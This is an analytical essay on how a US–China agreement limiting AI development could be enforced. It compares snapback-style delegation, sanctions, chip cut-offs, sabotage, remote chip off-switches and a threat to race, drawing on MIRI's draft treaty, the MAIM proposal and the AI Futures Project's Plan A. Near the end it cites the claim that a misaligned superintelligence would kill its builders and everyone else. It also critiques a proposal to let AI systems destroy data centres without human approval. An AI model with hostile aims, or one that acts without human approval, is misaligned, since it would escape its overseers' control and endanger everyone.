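In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council normally has to vote for sanctions, so Russia or China could have vetoed any new ones. The negotiators got round this with a procedure known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The Council then had 30 days to vote to continue the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions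 returned, so a veto could only block continued relief. In effect, the decision belonged to whichever eligible participant was least willing to forgive.

Even so, the threat to Iran was weaker than it looked. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which took away much of what Iran had gained by signing. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began exceeding them. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that a country that had left the deal couldn't use it.

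France, Germany and Britain waited until August 28, 2025, to trigger the mechanism, less than two months before it was due to expire. They then offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and addressed its stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister said that Iran had made workable proposals and that France had failed to get American approval for a compromise. So both sides were still bargaining over forgiveness after the countdown had started. On September 19, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

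Snapback had overcome the veto, as its designers intended, but it couldn't make anyone enforce the restored sanctions. In June 2026 Russia and China still denied that the sanctions had returned. The American representative accused two members of blocking a report from the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The punishment also left the Europeans with less information. Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with inspectors, who were still trying to learn what had happened to 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

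An AI agreement between two powers couldn't simply copy the Iranian mechanism. Suppose the limits on AI lapsed 30 days after a breach unless both governments voted to keep them. Both would prefer restraint to a race, so they would vote to keep the limits and the breach would go unpunished. Requiring a vote to keep the limits helps only if somebody who would rather punish must also consent. With only two parties, that would have to be somebody inside the injured country. An American law could, for example, make the limits on American developers expire after an official finding of a breach unless the Senate voted to renew them.

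### Who could refuse to forgive a breach of AI limits?

A legislature has the advantage of acting in public and being slow to reverse itself. It can help even without formal power. Many senators were angry at President Kennedy's restraint over Cuba in 1962. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, thought their anger embarrassed Kennedy but may have shown the Soviets that his patience had political limits. But Congress also has to pay for its threats, and its reluctance to fund missile defences weakened Washington's bargaining position over Krasnoyarsk.

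Security agencies come closer to the distrustful official in the example, since their job is to expect the next breach. Schelling described American proposals to let military commanders decide on using nuclear weapons, which would "substitute military boldness for civilian hesitancy". But the armed forces aren't always bolder, as the Joint Chiefs' caution over Krasnoyarsk showed. A president can also dismiss an agency's head or change its orders overnight without telling the public, so an agency on its own does badly on both visibility and permanence.

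AI companies may be the most natural candidates. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that companies, rather than the government, currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI in the United States. A company that raced would collect the profits but bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, much like Schelling's salaried agent. The government could give each developer a licence to exceed the limits as soon as an independent panel confirmed a breach. To forgive the violator, the government would then have to revoke the licences, which the companies could challenge in court.

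Several leading developers have called for slowing down, but each would worry that its American competitors would use such a licence. Forgiveness would then require all of them to hold back, and no company could promise that for the others. That rivalry might keep the threat credible even if no company wanted a race.

But companies are more like the agent that enjoys racing than the one that only wants the breach punished. After a period of racing, they would have new data centres to pay for and new models to sell, so they would press to extend the licences. The licences would need an end date that the companies couldn't lobby to postpone, which may be harder to arrange than the licences themselves.

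China could hardly use any of these agents. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the armed forces and can overrule any Chinese company, so no agent in China could credibly refuse the leadership's order to forgive. Schelling made the related point that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to tie themselves to public opinion. Delegation might therefore deter China from cheating without deterring the United States. Beijing would have to rely on its leader's reputation for not forgiving, and it might demand something in return for signing an agreement in which only Washington's threat was automatic.

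### What an unforgiving agent would cost

An agent chosen because it ignores excuses will also ignore valid ones. Anything that stops a government from forgiving a cheat will also stop it from sparing an innocent rival after a false alarm. The two governments could reduce this danger by letting neutral inspectors or a joint panel decide whether a breach had occurred, and leaving the agent to decide only how to respond. The evidence shouldn't come from a company or agency that wants to race.

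The government might also keep the right to overrule its agent, but at some loss to itself. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking, a government does best with a strict banker whom it can overrule on these terms, because it will then step in only after an extreme shock. In the running example, suppose that a public fight over cancelling the punishment would lower the government's payoff by 3. Cancelling an ordinary one-period race gains it only 2, so the race goes ahead. If the race also carries a chance c of a catastrophe that reduces all later payoffs to zero, cancelling gains 2 + 27c, which exceeds 3 once c is above about 4 percent. The punishment would therefore stand at the 2 percent hazard used earlier, but the government would stop the race if scientists discovered that it was much more dangerous than that, which gives the violator a strong reason to claim that they have.

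Some agents may look for a breach because they want to leave the agreement. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. In the running example, a would-be violator does better to cheat first if it sees more than a 44 percent chance of a one-period race next period even if it complies.

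Putting a hawk in charge of the response could also frighten the other side. Patell and Guest suggest ways the United States could persuade its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes. A government that put a well-known hawk in charge of its AI programme after a breach would signal nearly the opposite. Patell and Guest also warn that a country's aims can change as its officials are replaced, or as overwhelming power comes within reach. An agent that cared only about enforcing the treaty when it was appointed might think differently once racing had given its country a lead.

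The danger is greatest if both governments appoint unforgiving agents. The two owners who hired sales-minded managers each had good reason to, but both ended up poorer. Two unforgiving agents would do no such harm if monitoring were perfect, since neither would ever have to act, but after a false alarm they could start a race that neither government had the authority to stop.

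## Are there punishments safer than racing?

A race is dangerous no matter who has the authority to start it, so several published plans for limiting AI rely on other punishments, such as stopping chip sales, disabling the violator's computers or attacking its data centres.

These punishments face the same two tests as penance and a mutual race. The first (the lever) is whether the punishment hurts even a violator who refuses to cooperate. The second (the reward) is whether the injured side would rather carry it out than forgive.

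### A treaty that permits force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also require all but the smallest clusters of chips to move to monitored sites.

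Under the draft, a government that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, which the other side must give within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, however, the Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would govern by unanimous consensus. If that rule covers findings of guilt, the accused country would have to vote to find itself guilty. Either way, it could block a short-notice inspection, because the draft explicitly requires consensus for one. So the Council's punishments fail the first test.

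A separate article avoids the veto by letting any member act alone if it has "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN. After that it may sabotage the project, seize chips or carry out limited military strikes. It must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the attacker also sits on the Council and could presumably block a finding against itself, so in practice each side would judge its own case.

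Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. This is probably the weakest promise in the draft, because the state that most needs to keep it has just broken the agreement or denies having done so.

The rules on leaving are stricter than Kyoto's. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters during that time, and other members may still attack it later if it works on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme, and the sanctions that followed didn't stop it.

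The draft does not include racing among its responses. If superintelligence threatens everyone wherever it is built, as MIRI believes, a second project to build it would not remedy the first.

### What sanctions cost the country that imposes them

A government can impose sanctions without the target's consent, so sanctions pass the first test if they hurt the target enough. Whether they pass the second depends largely on how much they hurt the government imposing them.

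The tariff war of 2025 is a discouraging example. In April, the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China raised its own to 125 percent and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In May, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points each. Neither was punishing a treaty breach, so the comparison is imperfect, but they took only about a month to bargain away measures that were hurting both.

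Cutting off chips looks more promising because it slows the violator's AI programme directly, but it also costs the suppliers money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American export controls on particular Chinese companies had cost the affected American suppliers about $130 billion in market value, or $857 million each on average. In the spring of 2025, the chip designer Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted a chip the company made for the Chinese market.

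The United States has nevertheless restricted chip sales to China for years without any breach to punish. Evidently it often thinks slowing China is worth the lost sales, and a government with that view would rather punish a breach than forgive it. But the same preference weakens the threat, because China can't lose chips it isn't getting, much as Pakistan had little American aid left to lose when it tested its bomb in 1998. An agreement would first have to give China fuller access to American chips, and China would have to believe the supply would continue as long as it complied.

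The threat of a chip cut-off may also work only for a limited time. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an American rule that aimed to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China had enough chips of its own to offer an alternative. Once China can make enough good chips for itself, a cut-off will do little. Even before then, a violator would keep the chips it already has, and a developer with a stockpile could train several more models before the shortage slowed it down.

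China has no comparable control over American chips and would have to punish breaches by other means, such as restricting rare earths. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI already risk conflict and undermine cooperation on safety.

### Would a government sabotage its rival's project?

Sabotage acts on the hardware that the violator already has. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a strategy based on sabotage and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

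Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival about to dominate it through AI has a strong motive to stop the rival first. Large AI projects depend on conspicuous data centres and are relatively easy to sabotage. A government should therefore expect its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and so should not make one. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage to open attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty with no force behind it would fail.

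The running example shows when this threat would be credible. Suppose an attack stops the violator for one period, in which it gets 0 and the injured side gets 4, and both then return to restraint. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 4 + 0.9 × 27 = 28.3 to the violator, less than the 30 from keeping the agreement, so the attack is harsh enough to deter cheating.

For the injured side, the attack is worth 31 if it doesn't lead to war. Suppose that war reduces every later payoff to zero. If the violator won't stop, the alternative is a permanent race worth 10, and attacking is better if the chance of war is below about 68 percent. But if the violator offers to return to restraint, forgiving it is worth 30, and attacking is better only if the chance of war is below about 3 percent. Few governments would be that sure of avoiding war after bombing a nuclear power's data centres. They might be that sure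 about sabotage that nobody could trace to them, but an untraceable punishment also makes it harder to teach the violator that breaches are punished.

So the threat is believable against a violator that keeps going, but much less so against one that apologises. It is still useful, but a violator can break the agreement, stop when caught and keep what it has learned.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough or agree on where the red lines are. They also worry about escalation and question the comparison with nuclear weapons.

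Deciding what should trigger an attack is probably the hardest of these problems. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect one. There is no comparable signal that a state is approaching superintelligence. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, discussing a related scheme, asks what nuclear deterrence would be like if the only sign of a launch were a quarrelsome panel of experts agreeing that one might have happened. A government that waits for certainty may attack after the violator has copied its model elsewhere, while one that acts on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary training run. A state also gains less by complying if it expects its rival to attack whoever pulls ahead, whether or not anybody has cheated.

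Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that governments will sometimes attack a project they fear. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could.

### Data centres held hostage

The AI Futures Project tried to make such an attack less likely to start a war. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario that runs to 2040. In it, the United States and China freeze most progress in AI software around 2030, just before that progress would accelerate explosively, but keep building computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors would account for about 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both governments can audit.

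Plan A's ultimate punishment is "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. In case someone bypassed the codes, each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that China firing missiles at data centres outside Washington could easily start a world war. Seizing a site in Mongolia, he said, would do great economic damage but kill far fewer people.

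This punishment hurts the violator whether or not it cooperates, as long as the injured side acts quickly enough. It is much more doubtful that the injured side would be willing to carry it out, because the violator would destroy the injured side's data centres in return.

Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He points out that in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from striking first. Here the country that destroys its rival's data centres is the one striking first, so fear of retaliation protects the violator.

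Suppose the injured government expects to lose everything if the rival's project ends in disaster or conquest, and nothing if it turns out well. Suppose also that destroying the data centres would remove the danger, but the government would lose a share c of everything it values. It should destroy them only if it puts the chance of disaster or conquest above c. If it would lose a tenth, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough. If its economy depends so heavily on AI that it would lose half, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. Under Plan A, AI is expected to produce enormous economic growth, so the threat would weaken every year that the plan succeeded.

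Davidson thinks the cost would be even higher, because the violator could quickly rebuild unless the injured side also destroyed the violator's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. The violator would do the same in return. By then, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. He cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against controls on its chips as an early example of the political resistance he expects.

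The threat would also be lopsided. Davidson notes that in the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps some older chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, and these would survive. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth. The United States might welcome that change, but if China carried out the threat in response to an American violation, it would hurt itself more than the United States.

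Kokotajlo accepts that the harm would be huge and says it should be. He doesn't want either government to destroy data centres over a tariff, so the punishment has to be one a government would use only to prevent something worse. He also accepts that it might fail. In one case he describes, a new American president lets companies build superintelligence because their safety evidence looks good. Other countries think things will probably be fine and are "too chicken" to destroy the data centres. He considers even this an improvement on today, because the world would have had several extra years to study the risks and the danger would look low enough for others to tolerate. But the decision would then depend on how well frightened and hopeful governments could judge the danger, and he calls such mistakes his main worry.

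Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres after a violation, without human approval. Such systems would be the ultimate unforgiving agents, but nobody could stop the destruction after a false alarm. Both governments would also have to trust AI with the decision while holding back AI because they didn't trust it.

### What happens before the last resort?

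Plan A says much less about smaller breaches. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario provides no procedure for settling such a dispute, only a way for two well-informed governments to put pressure on each other, which it likens to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." Neither government would readily make its economy vulnerable to the other without first knowing how they would resolve disagreements. The essay adds that any tie-breaking procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

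In the comments, the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought their looser arrangement was better than none. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably couldn't credibly threaten to destroy China's data centres over the learning method. It could threaten tariffs, export controls or an Olympic snub. This leaves a wide gap between tariffs and economic ruin, which a violator could exploit by cheating in small steps.

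Chip-based limits could fill some of that gap if the rival could switch chips off without destroying them. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. After a small breach, the injured side could withhold the codes for a few percent of the violator's chips for a month, then restore them. In the running example, suppose a larger shutdown cuts the violator's payoff from 3 to 1 for one period. Cheating is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, slightly less than the 30 from complying. The injured side still gets its 3, so it has no reason to forgive unless the violator offers it something.

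That changes if the violator can switch off the injured side's chips in return. Both then get 1 for the period, as they would in a race, and both would rather cancel the punishment. A neutral custodian could hold both sets of codes and withhold them only from the side found to have cheated. But the custodian would have extraordinary power over both economies, and the two governments would have to agree on what proof of cheating it would need.

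The switch also has to work, and Davidson warns that a violator could secretly disable it before cheating. Scher and colleagues treat tamper-resistant chip controls as still to be developed, and would start instead with inspectors who have physical access. A government might also use the switch in an unrelated dispute. A commenter on the *AI 2040* essay observes that if China's economy relied less on AI than America's, China could gain by provoking a shutdown in both countries.

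### Comparing the responses

The ratings below are rough judgements of responses to a breach by one of two nuclear powers. "Risk of AI catastrophe" means the change in that risk compared with letting the violator carry on alone.

| Response | Harm to the violator | Cost to the injured side | Risk of AI catastrophe | Risk of war | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | High, if it fears a race | High | Usually higher | Moderate, as the stakes rise | The race can stop, but the new capabilities remain |
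| Tariffs and financial sanctions | Moderate and slow | Moderate | Little change | Low | Easy |
| Cutting chip supply | Low at first, then growing | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Lower, after a delay | Low to moderate | Easy, until the violator makes its own chips |
| Switching off chips | High, if the switch works | Low, unless the violator does the same | Lower | Low to moderate | Easy |
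| Covert sabotage | Moderate delay | Low, unless discovered | Lower for a time | Moderate | Partial |
| Destroying both sides' data centres | Very high | Very high | Lower while both rebuild | Moderate to high | Very slow |
| Open military attack | High | Potentially ruinous | Lower for a time | High | Very slow |

Switching off the violator's chips is the best option, but it requires hardware that neither country has installed and a way to deal with retaliation. Until both exist, the punishments that a government can easily tolerate will take effect slowly, and faster ones will risk war.

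### Should racing remain the last resort?

The argument for keeping the threat to race is that every other punishment can fail. A violator might have stockpiled chips, disabled the switches and hidden its project well enough to survive sabotage, and its nuclear weapons might rule out an attack. The injured side can race without access to the violator's territory or anyone's permission. In the running example, the injured side gets 0 from holding back against a violator that never stops and 10 from racing. If the violator knew its rival would never race, it would only have to outlast the sanctions.

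Kokotajlo offers a milder version of this argument. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep moving, and the governments can adjust those projects' speed to stay ahead of any secret one, which might not require going very fast. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. The team put the chance that it would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the whole deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50 percent.

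That second figure is a reason to worry about a race after the deal collapsed. Davidson calculates from the plan's assumptions that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, and less than a day after one in 2040.

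The last figure is hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research steps take a fixed time however many chips a company has, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. But even a tenfold speed-up would compress a year of research into about five weeks. Two governments could hardly race for a fixed period and then stop, since the race might be over before the injured side had confirmed the breach.

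To threaten a race at short notice, a government has to keep chips, power and engineers ready, and its rival will do the same. A government that breaks the agreement can then race with the capacity it kept for deterrence. This is the main reason to think that relying on the threat defeats the agreement's purpose. The other reason is that a race may not be worth winning. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with ours, would kill its builders along with everybody else. A government that signed the agreement because it believed this would be threatening to do what it had signed to prevent.

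Davidson would reduce the danger by stopping construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would need time to build before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers to limit software because a data centre can be destroyed, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. His team's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce.

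Davidson's version weakens the threat to race, since a slow race deters a violator less, but it gives the milder punishments more time to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Sanctions too slow to stop a project with working data centres might still stop one that first had to build chip factories.
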